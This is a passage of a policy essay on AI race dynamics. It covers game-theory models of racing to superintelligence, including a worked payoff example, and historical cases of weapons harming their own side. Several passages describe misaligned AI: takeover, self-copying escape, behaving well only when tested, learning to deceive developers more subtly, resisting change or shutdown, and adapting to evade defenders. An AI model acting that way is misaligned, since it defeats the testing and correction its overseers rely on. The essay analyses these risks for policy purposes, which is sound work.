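Other versions of the view also tend to borrow the weapon view's assumption that a single system could gain a decisive advantage, and they often describe the outcome as a contest with a winner. Rendall and colleagues end by warning that "AI itself wins the race". In their account, though, the AI behaves less like a weapon than like another great power, one that has interests, fears attack and might end up at the top of the international order. Strategists can readily understand such a threat. But a great power has an embassy, a territory and something to lose, and it is unclear how anyone would deter or bargain with a misaligned program that had copied itself onto thousands of computers.

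This argument therefore differs from the weapon view mainly in its remedies. Getting a better weapon first may help against a rival's weapon, but if the danger is the system itself, whoever builds it first is the first to face that danger. How much this should change a government's decision to race depends on how likely the danger is and on what its rivals do. Game models such as the "Manhattan Trap" are used to study this question.

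### What the view leaves out

A country could solve alignment completely and still suffer most of the harm that Fearon expects from AGI. Fearon thinks the main threat is that AGI will help individuals and small groups with biological, chemical or even radiological weapons, and with propaganda that destroys trust. The systems would be following their users' instructions. A government that worried only about AI escaping human control might release a model that follows instructions perfectly to everyone.

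The argument may also leave out whom the system obeys. Hall treats a company, a government and the AI itself as possible dictators, and only the AI would have to be misaligned. AI companies have worried about this for years. In the Volokh Conspiracy version of his essay (2026), Hall recalls that in 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever urged Elon Musk against a structure for OpenAI that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to. Carvalho (2025) complains in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed the political and economic risks. That is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which rules out a dictatorship because no one would survive, but less fair of Rendall and colleagues, who warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

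The gradual handover of decisions to AI fits the four premises worst of all, because it doesn't require any system to seek power. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, think that a free society needs a state that is neither too strong nor too weak, and that AGI could upset the balance in either direction. For example, it could automate decisions that officials now make at their own discretion, such as whether to excuse a missed deadline. Aguirre argues that ministers and executives who took advice from a superhuman AI could not follow its reasoning. If it gave them a convincing explanation, it might have given an equally convincing one for the opposite decision. They would therefore have little basis for overruling it, even if its goals were exactly what its developers intended.

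## How a chance of losing control changes the payoff from racing

The risk of losing control of a superintelligence lowers a country's payoff from racing to build one, and if the risk is large enough, the contest is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Many people see the contest between the United States and China this way, so they think each government has to race even if it accepts that it might lose control. If they are right, warning both governments about the danger will make them unhappier without slowing either of them down.

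### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow from them.

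Racing risks provoking a first strike, as Aschenbrenner also admits. Katzke and Futerman add that the conditions that would make an attack unlikely also weaken the case for racing. If China did not understand what superintelligence could do, there would be nobody to race against. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Like Aschenbrenner, they also worry that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could take power at home.

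If AI could give one state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be more likely as well as more harmful. The system would have to be far ahead of other countries' AI as well as their armies. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see the lead growing and catch up or intervene. A decisive advantage is therefore most plausible in an intelligence explosion, which would leave developers very little time to work out how to control each new system.

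This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to be all-powerful but isn't worried about controlling it. It shows that the risk is higher if the racers are right about military power than if they are wrong, but not how high it is. Katzke and Futerman say that they take no position on the likelihood of losing control, yet they end that part of their argument by calling the probability high. The size of the risk matters because they conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does but will race if it expects the other to, whereas with a small enough risk it would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

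### A worked example

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Each values the outcomes as follows:

- winning the race and controlling the result: 100
- mutual restraint: 20, since both keep their security and the benefits of ordinary AI
- the rival winning and controlling the result: −100
- anyone losing control: −1,000

If only one state races, it wins unless it loses control, which happens with probability *s*. If both race, one of them loses control with probability *r*, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. The probability *r* is probably higher than *s*, because competitors have less time for safety.

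If the rival holds back, racing is worth 100 × (1 − *s*) − 1,000 × *s*, or 100 − 1,100*s*, while holding back is worth 20. Racing is the better choice only if *s* is below 80/1,100, or about 7.3%. In general, the threshold is (*W* − *R*)/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning, *R* the value of mutual restraint and *D* the damage from losing control.

If both states race, this state's expected gain from winning and expected loss from losing cancel out, leaving an expected payoff of −1,000*r*. If only the rival races, this state gets −100 when the rival succeeds and −1,000 when the rival loses control, for an expected payoff of −100 − 900*s*. So when the rival races, racing is better only if *r* is below 0.1 + 0.9*s*.

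| Risk if one races (*s*) | Risk if both race (*r*) | Race against a restrained rival (holding back gives 20) | Race against a racing rival | Hold back against a racing rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | −100 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 10% | 45 | −100 | −145 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 15% | −10 | −150 | −190 | Trust dilemma |
| 10% | 25% | −10 | −250 | −190 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

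The weapon view in effect sets both risks to zero, because a weapon is under its owner's control. Racing is then the better choice for each state. It is still the better choice with risks of 5% and 10%, although both states end up with −100 when they could have had 20. A modest risk of catastrophe can therefore make a race much worse for both sides without giving either a reason to leave it.

At 10% and 15%, neither state wants to race alone, but each would still race if it expected the other to. A state should hold back if it is more than about 57% sure that its rival will too. At 10% and 25%, it should hold back even if it knows the rival is racing. That would be hard for any president to accept, since it means watching an enemy try to build a superweapon and hoping that the enemy either fails harmlessly or shows mercy.

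In a fourth case, the risk is 5% when one state races and 20% when both do, and each wants to race only if the other holds back. This is the game of chicken, where the advantage goes to whichever state first convinces the other that it will never stop.

The thresholds depend heavily on how bad it would be to lose control. If the damage were 200 instead of 1,000, racing against a restrained rival would be the better choice up to a risk of about 27%. If it were 10,000, the limit would be 0.8%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses almost the same model but gives mutual restraint a value of zero. Its threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who wrote that restraint makes sense only if the chance of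 doom is well above 50%. In the post's model, that is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than victory is good.

Aschenbrenner would object that *s* is not fixed, since the leader could spend part of its lead on safety. If a comfortable lead brought *s* down to 3%, racing alone would be worth 67, and he would be right to prefer it to restraint. But a state that races hoping for a 3% risk might find that its rival has kept up and that it faces *r* instead.

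### Why competition adds to the danger

Several researchers have modelled how a race makes developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early example, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

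A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team cuts safety until the better chance of winning is no longer worth the added risk.

If capabilities range from 0 to *µ*, and *n* teams with enmity *e* race without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. With two teams, and both *µ* and *e* equal to 1, the safety level is one half and so is the chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams that mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), it falls to zero. It is plausible that lower enmity would make a real race safer, but not that it would make one perfectly safe.

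How much a team can gain by cutting corners also matters. When skill mostly decides the race (a large *µ*), teams gain little by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards approaches where risk-taking brings little advantage. Merging teams usually helps as well.

The model's most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team knows only its own capability or all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader who knows that someone is close behind. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the effect depends on what the information reveals. Teams that discover they are far apart may relax, while teams that discover they are close may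 start cutting corners.

An experiment suggests that fear of losing affects how much risk people take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately but built up a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Unsafe choices depended on the opponent's actions, how the player had started and the fear of falling behind, as well as the player's attitude to risk. However, the risk was private, so the players were more like companies risking bankruptcy than states risking everybody's future.

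### When a rival is already racing

For a government whose rival is already racing, the most important question is probably how much danger it would add by joining. RAND's main model of the race assumes it would add none. In this model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x*, less than one half, of coming first. Each country's payoff falls by *c*, for the added risk of catastrophe, whether one or both accelerate.

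The contest is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Suppose being first is worth 100 (*A*), being second is worth 20 (*B*), and the slower country has a 25% chance of winning (*x*). Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. Being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the extra 25% chance is worth 20, and each country will accelerate if the shared cost (*c*) is below 20. If the cost is higher, the contest becomes a coordination game, which here is the same as a trust dilemma.

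In this model, a country's best response to a rival that accelerates is always to accelerate too. The full risk is present as soon as one country accelerates, so the other can improve its chance of winning without adding to that risk. The same holds in the worked example if *r* equals *s*, because a state that holds back then bears as much risk as one that races. Restraint becomes the best response to a racing rival only if a second racer adds substantially to the risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives a reason to expect greater danger with two, since each team in it cuts safety in response to the others.

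RAND's researchers also consider a race that lasts for many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries benefit from ordinary progress in AI. Each can hold back on the understanding that if either accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. This threat works well if AGI is probably many rounds away and steady development is better for both countries than a continuing race. It is much weaker if AGI is likely to arrive in the next round, because a country that cheats may win before the other can punish it. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while AGI seems far away, which is also when an agreement seems least urgent. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, is more pessimistic about a single round, finding that the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

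*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same three outcomes as the worked example in a more elaborate model. Two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, either racing or careful pacing can sustain itself, and if it is high, racing cannot sustain itself. Disaster hurts these firms only by ending their profits, so the result does not depend on their caring about humanity. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress does not rule out a race if each firm expects the other to race.

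### Making restraint worth more

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. A country gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. The points are meant only to rank the outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change them one step at a time.

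They first lower the value of a race between the two countries from 2 to 1 to account for its dangers, which include a takeover by misaligned AGI, preventive war and a gradual handover of control. Solving alignment would remove only the danger of a takeover. The others require laws, treaties and public debate, which are slow and which governments can't speed up just because AI is moving faster.

A race also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether a system is dangerous, and the result is of little use to a developer under too much pressure to stop. Racing also leaves less time for the research. If AI advances twice as fast, scientists have half as long to study each generation of systems, or to use it in safety work, before the next replaces it.

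This doesn't yet make the contest a trust dilemma, because a country that expects its rival to hold back still gets more by racing alone. The authors therefore lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, arguing that the first country to build AGI might not get a decisive advantage. It might need to be many steps ahead, and theft or sabotage could erase its lead. Even an intelligence explosion might not help, because it could leave no country in control. They also raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperated could share safety research and reduce the risk of war. With these values, each country prefers restraint if the other holds back.

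One weakness in these steps is that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count most of the danger only where both countries race, while the temptation to race alone depends on the payoff when only one does. They revise that payoff mainly because they doubt the military advantage. A government that was sure of the advantage could accept much of what they say about the dangers of a two-sided race and still want to race against a cautious rival. In the worked example, *s*, the risk of losing control when racing alone, removes this temptation. They could make the same argument more directly by applying the risk of losing control to a lone racer as well.

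Rendall and colleagues take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think this case is unrealistic because a country's own choice affects its rival's. An American crash programme could convince Chinese leaders that they need one too. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that raced because it believed a Chinese race was inevitable could cause China to start racing.

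### When leaders disagree with the numbers

Katzke and Futerman assume that leaders understand what superintelligence would mean. But a leader might believe in the military advantage and doubt the danger, since people can easily imagine a powerful weapon and have no experience of one that takes over. Suppose Chinese leaders think the risk is 2% if they race alone and 5% if both countries race. With the payoffs in the worked example, they will race whatever the United States does. American leaders who believe the risks are 10% and 15% would prefer that both countries hold back, but they will race too once they realise that China will. Because one sceptical government is enough to start a race, a government that took the danger seriously would want its rival to believe in it too, and would have good reason to share its evidence.

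A leader's interests may also differ from the country's. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that building superintelligence quickly could decide whether a person in power dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The post's author replies that most government leaders are not thinking about this, though the heads of AI companies might be. If winning were worth 500 to a leader instead of 100, he would race against a restrained rival at any risk below 32%. A ruler who expected victory to keep him in office for life might reason the same way.

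Fear of losing the race can lead a state to build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, so it goes ahead because 10% is the lower risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back too.

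In the worked example, a rival's victory is much less bad than losing control. If both were valued at −1,000, a state facing risks of 10% and 15% would still prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, but it would need to be about 94% sure that its rival would hold back, instead of 57%. Hatred of the other side can therefore raise the trust needed for restraint above what two enemies are ever likely to have, even though it does not by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. A ruler who felt that way, and valued his own rule above his nation's survival, would join a race even if he was certain it would end in a loss of control.

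A government may also think that its rival is more careless. Suppose China would have a 25% chance of losing control if it raced alone. An American government that held back would face that risk without any influence over it, and its payoff would be −325. Joining the race would be better even if the risk in a two-sided race were also 25%. This is the best argument for racing that takes misalignment seriously, but it applies only when the rival is already racing, so it gives no reason to start a race.

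### Checking that the other side has stopped

For a trust dilemma to end well, each government needs some way to tell what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections need not be perfect. Their payoff table gives mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, a two-sided race 1 and holding back alone 0. Taken literally, these numbers mean that a state should hold back even if it sees only a 12% chance that its rival will. Few governments would be so trusting, and the worked example shows how quickly the required confidence rises if they fear defeat.

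Katzke and Futerman discuss research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. This is hardest for technologies like AI that are widely used and have both military and civilian uses. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that a treaty on AI in general would fail. They are more hopeful about one limited to superintelligence, which would probably need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of any country's economy.

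The companies trying to build AGI also sell AI products to the public, so an inspector could find a large data centre without being able to tell whether it was training the next chatbot or something far more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their plan would also be harder to carry out if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

Ash also argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, so if it discovers that its enemy has cheated, it can still respond. But if a rival secretly builds an obedient superintelligence and turns it on, it may be too late to respond. The forum post also describes verification as the hard part.

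Secrecy and delay also matter in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The paper begins with two remarks from January 2026 that express the preferences of people in a trust dilemma. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

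In that model, a firm that stops cannot start again. If the risk is high and each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop before things go too far. If each firm is slow enough to learn that the other has stopped, or has too little confidence that its rival is rational, both may keep going until there is a disaster, even though each would prefer that both stop. Somewhat faster detection can even make matters worse at first, because it tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

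## Weapons that struck the side that used them

Real weapons have never been as safe for their owners as most versions of the weapon view assume. In five well-documented cases between 1915 and 2017, a weapon harmed people or companies on the side that made or used it, each time in a different way. In three of the five, the armed forces fixed the problem and kept using that kind of weapon. This is decent evidence that misaligned AI would be an ordinary engineering problem, provided that AI would fail in similar ways.

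### Gas and the wind

The British Army first used poison gas at Loos, in northern France, on 25 September 1915. It planned to release about 150 tons of chlorine from 5,500 cylinders in the front-line trenches and let the wind carry it to the Germans. Charles Foulkes, who commanded the gas companies, wrote in his diary that the wind was almost calm and very unfavourable, but that the battle could not be postponed. France had demanded the offensive, and Sir Douglas Haig, whose First Army made the attack, had argued against attacking without gas.

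At the Battle of Loos, the British gas cloud helped two divisions advance on the right of the attack. Elsewhere it hung around the British trenches or drifted back into them, and leaking cylinders and poorly trained crews made matters worse. In the first three days, the army suffered 2,639 casualties and seven deaths from its own gas. The National Army Museum's *Battle of Loos* gives a similar total and says that very few of the men died. The British had more than 50,000 casualties in the whole battle.

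Rubber connections fixed the leaks. The British went on using cylinders, partly because the wind on the Western Front usually blew towards the Germans, and they launched 150 of the war's 220 gas-cloud attacks. They also found ways to depend less on the weather. The Livens projector, a simple mortar dug into the ground, threw canisters of gas up to about 1,500 metres, and artillery shells eventually delivered some 85% of the toxic gas used in the war. These changes, along with much better masks, let armies protect their own men from chlorine, though it was as poisonous as ever.

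Foulkes knew about the danger before his men opened the cylinders. The army released the gas anyway because its timetable depended on an ally. A government racing to build superintelligence could easily face the same kind of pressure.

### A torpedo that turned around

On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang had two torpedoes left to sink a crippled Japanese transport in the Taiwan Strait. The crew first moved out of range and spent about an hour checking them. They inspected the gyroscopes, which keep a torpedo on course, and saw that the steering moved freely.

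The U.S. submarine Tang fired one torpedo that ran straight, then a second that curved sharply left as soon as it left the tube and circled back. Tang went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but the torpedo hit near the stern about twenty seconds after launch. According to the U.S. Navy's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, a damage report that draws on survivors' accounts, the manoeuvre only moved the impact farther aft. Seventy-eight men died, and the Japanese took the nine survivors prisoner.

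The warhead had a safety device that kept it from arming until the torpedo had travelled about 200 yards, which took roughly twelve seconds. The device would have prevented an explosion right beside the tube, but it gave no protection against a torpedo that came back eight seconds after arming.

Circular runs happened in fewer than 1% of American torpedo firings, and nobody was sure what caused them, according to the World War II Database's *Mark XVIII Torpedo*. The Navy could still guard against them. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, reports that the specifications for a later torpedo, the Mark 35, included a feature to stop it turning back on the ship that launched it.

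Homing torpedoes were a harder problem, because a torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship may steer towards the wrong one. According to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*, torpedoes dropped from aircraft had a switch that turned off homing above a set depth, such as 40 feet, to protect friendly ships on the surface, and some torpedoes ran straight until they were near the target. There were still some close calls, including one in which a homing torpedo nicknamed Fido chased the British carrier HMS Biter.

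These devices limited where a torpedo could go and when it could home in on a target, but none enabled it to tell friend from enemy. Narayanan and Kapoor would similarly limit an AI system's access without first determining its goals.

### A leak from the weapon's own factory

An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979 killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) traced the victims' movements and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military microbiology facility. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. The researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility through the air.

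Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He said that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had been blowing towards the city. His estimate is an insider's guess, but the number of deaths clearly depended on the weather that day.

Somebody soon noticed the workers' mistake, and it was easy to correct, but admitting it was much harder because the Soviet Union had promised in the Biological Weapons Convention to give up such weapons. The military did not tell local health authorities what they were dealing with, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that the authorities might have saved more people if they had known. Fifteen years later, The Moscow Times reported that American scientists suspected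 the facility was still operating.

The anthrax escaped from the facility where the Soviet military was working on it and killed Soviet citizens, although nobody had used it against an enemy. This fits the danger-to-builder view. The cause was a lapse in containment, however, which better procedures would have prevented. The case supports the idea that a dangerous technology can hurt its builder first, but it provides little evidence about whether such a technology might have goals of its own.

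### Code that kept spreading

On 27 June 2017, a program called NotPetya began destroying data in Ukraine. Britain, the United States and others have blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The attackers spread NotPetya through an update to MeDoc, accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but Fortune (2018) called it a weapon because it essentially destroyed the files. It could also spread between computers without anyone clicking on a bad link.

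About 80% of the systems NotPetya affected were in Ukraine, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *NotPetya (2017)*. The rest belonged to victims in many countries, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Merck. Fortune (2017) reported that in Russia, the oil company Rosneft was among the first to report an infection, and that sources told Reuters the state gas company Gazprom was also infected. The Moscow Times' *Britain Says Russian Military Behind NotPetya Cyberattack* (2018) gave an estimate of $900 million in total damage, while other estimates ran into the billions. The United States considered NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, according to EuRepoC's *Major Cyber Incident*.

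Russia's share of the damage seems to have been small. The Irregular Warfare Initiative found no reports of serious disruption at Rosneft or at the bank Sberbank, which was also hit, so it had to use Maersk and Merck as a rough guide to what the attack might have cost them. Russia cited the infections on its own territory when it denied responsibility. If the GRU was behind the attack, its weapon also hit Russia, but did too little damage there to give the GRU much reason to change the next one. Because Russia denies the attack, it has never announced any repair to the weapon.

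NotPetya also hurt the United States, which may have helped to make it. It used EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that the American National Security Agency (NSA) may have developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked. If the NSA did develop it, the attack on Merck and the American delivery company FedEx used a tool that their own government had failed to keep secret. The leak was a theft, and tighter security might have prevented it.

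### Automated defences and friendly aircraft

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two aircraft on its own side. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. A Patriot battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence. Both men aboard died.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several faults combined. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although Iraq was the only enemy, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The Tornado did not answer the coded radio signal that would have identified it as friendly, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The battery had not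 loaded the codes for a second, simpler signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew knew less than they should have about what else was in the air.

The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

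*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that in April, two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. The jet was shot down and its pilot died. In another incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery, but the U.S. Army (2004) said nobody was hurt.

The Patriot was otherwise a success. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. But two of its eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions, or more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. The system operated largely automatically, which would have worked well against a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

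The board recommended giving operators more control, and the Army kept the Patriot in service but changed its hardware, software and procedures. A British commander asked for Tornado crews to test their identification signal with a controller after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that would work no matter how the equipment failed.

### How far repair goes

Gas, torpedoes and the Patriot are good precedents for treating dangerous faults as ordinary engineering problems, and someone who expects AI to become safer through use can fairly cite them. Armies and navies did not have to perfect these weapons before using them. They found out what had gone wrong, or at least what to guard against, and made the next accident less likely.

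Even a known fault can go unfixed for years. The signal that should have protected the Tornado had performed badly in many earlier training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed hard enough to fix it properly. A state may have the engineers to make a weapon safer but not do so until someone dies.

Giving people more control doesn't eliminate friendly fire either. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The Navy blamed a lack of joint training and the crew's failure to challenge the mistake forcefully enough. In March 2026 three American F-15s went down over Kuwait, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti pilot was the likely cause. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported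 that another American aircraft shot down an F-16 near the strait on 4 December 2026. Armed forces accept some of these accidents because each one is limited and the survivors can learn from it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Repair was possible in these cases because the weapons did nothing to prevent it. The torpedo that sank Tang had passed an inspection an hour earlier, and the Tornado's crew did not know that their identification equipment had failed. An ordinary machine can therefore have a hidden fault, but neither of these machines was actively concealing one, and a more careful check would have had a better chance of finding it. The deliberate concealment at Sverdlovsk was by Soviet officials, not by the weapon.

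A misaligned AI system might behave well because it could tell it was being tested, which would make more testing less useful than it is for torpedoes. Trying to fix the system could make things worse, because punishing the deceptions developers caught might teach it to deceive them in ways they did not catch. The five weapons had no model of their operators and no reason to resist being changed or switched off.

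The harm from these weapons was also limited. Chlorine thins out as it drifts, a torpedo has one warhead, and anthrax rarely passes from one person to another. Even the disaster that Alibekov imagined would have left the Soviet Union and its scientists in place to investigate, whereas the worst outcomes that Rendall and colleagues worry about might leave nobody able to fix the problem.

The Patriot is the best precedent for a gradual loss of control, in which people formally keep the power to decide but mostly follow the machine. The AI Incident Database lists both shootdowns, and its reports on them include The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). The Cove, an Australian Army site, draws the lesson that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. In Shah and colleagues' terms, this was probably a plain mistake, since the computer had no information that the Tornado was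 friendly. It resembles misalignment only in that the criteria were a poor stand-in for what the Army wanted. Once the Army understood the problem, it could change the software without worrying that the Patriot would work around the change.

NotPetya is the closest of these cases to an escaped AI. Once released, it spread by itself beyond the country it was aimed at and into the country that had apparently launched it. An army can stop firing gas shells, but the GRU could not have called NotPetya back. However, every copy ran the same fixed instructions, so engineers who took one apart could learn how the others would behave. An escaped AI agent could change its methods when defenders discovered them, and studying one copy might not show what the others would do next.

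## Weapons whose danger to their owner was weighed in advance

Scientists and governments have sometimes asked, before anyone used a weapon, whether it might ruin its owner. The Manhattan Project checked whether its bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. The strategist Herman Kahn explained what was wrong with a machine built to destroy the world, President Richard Nixon gave up germ weapons, and climate scientists warned that a nuclear attack could starve the attacker. The danger helped rule out Kahn's machine and the American germ weapons, but no state gave up nuclear weapons because of it.

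### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and if the energy released made more nitrogen fuse, the fire could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, later head of the laboratory's theoretical division, told the story in an interview published by Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe worked through the problem, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and thought that Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced.

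Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at enormous speed. Even then, the reaction spreads only if each new layer of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Most of the loss is radiation that hot electrons emit as they pass nuclei, and it escapes because air is transparent. Stars keep burning because their radiation cannot easily escape, as Bethe (2020) explained in an article first published in 1946.

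In August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report. They assumed the worst wherever the physics was uncertain, and still found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, although the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Just above 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Even then, the hot electrons would have lost so much energy to the surrounding light that the reaction would have died out.

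Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence was poor. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory made the answer firmer. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

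### Where "three in a million" came from

According to a popular story, Compton decided in advance how much risk to accept. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that he had told her he would stop if the chance of vaporising the Earth was "more than approximately three in one million". In the story, the calculation came out slightly lower, so the project went on. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints her words and Bethe's reply from the 1970s that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

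Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's remarks in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Horgan later changed the number to one in three million, a ninth of the original risk, and a newspaper repeated his mistake in 2025.

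Bethe had been less categorical soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the first test had carried greater risks than a hydrogen bomb would, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

Nobody seems to have calculated a probability. The physicists had an argument with a safety margin, and the remaining risk was a mistake in that argument, which they could not measure from the calculation itself. Weapons physicists did make mistakes: in the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert.

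It is also unclear whether a worse answer would have stopped the project. Buck quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. But according to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer decided to keep working on the bomb while others worked on the calculation, because they feared that Germany would get one first. Hitler's armaments minister recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" when he heard of a similar danger in 1942. Germany mostly gave up on a bomb that year, but for practical reasons.

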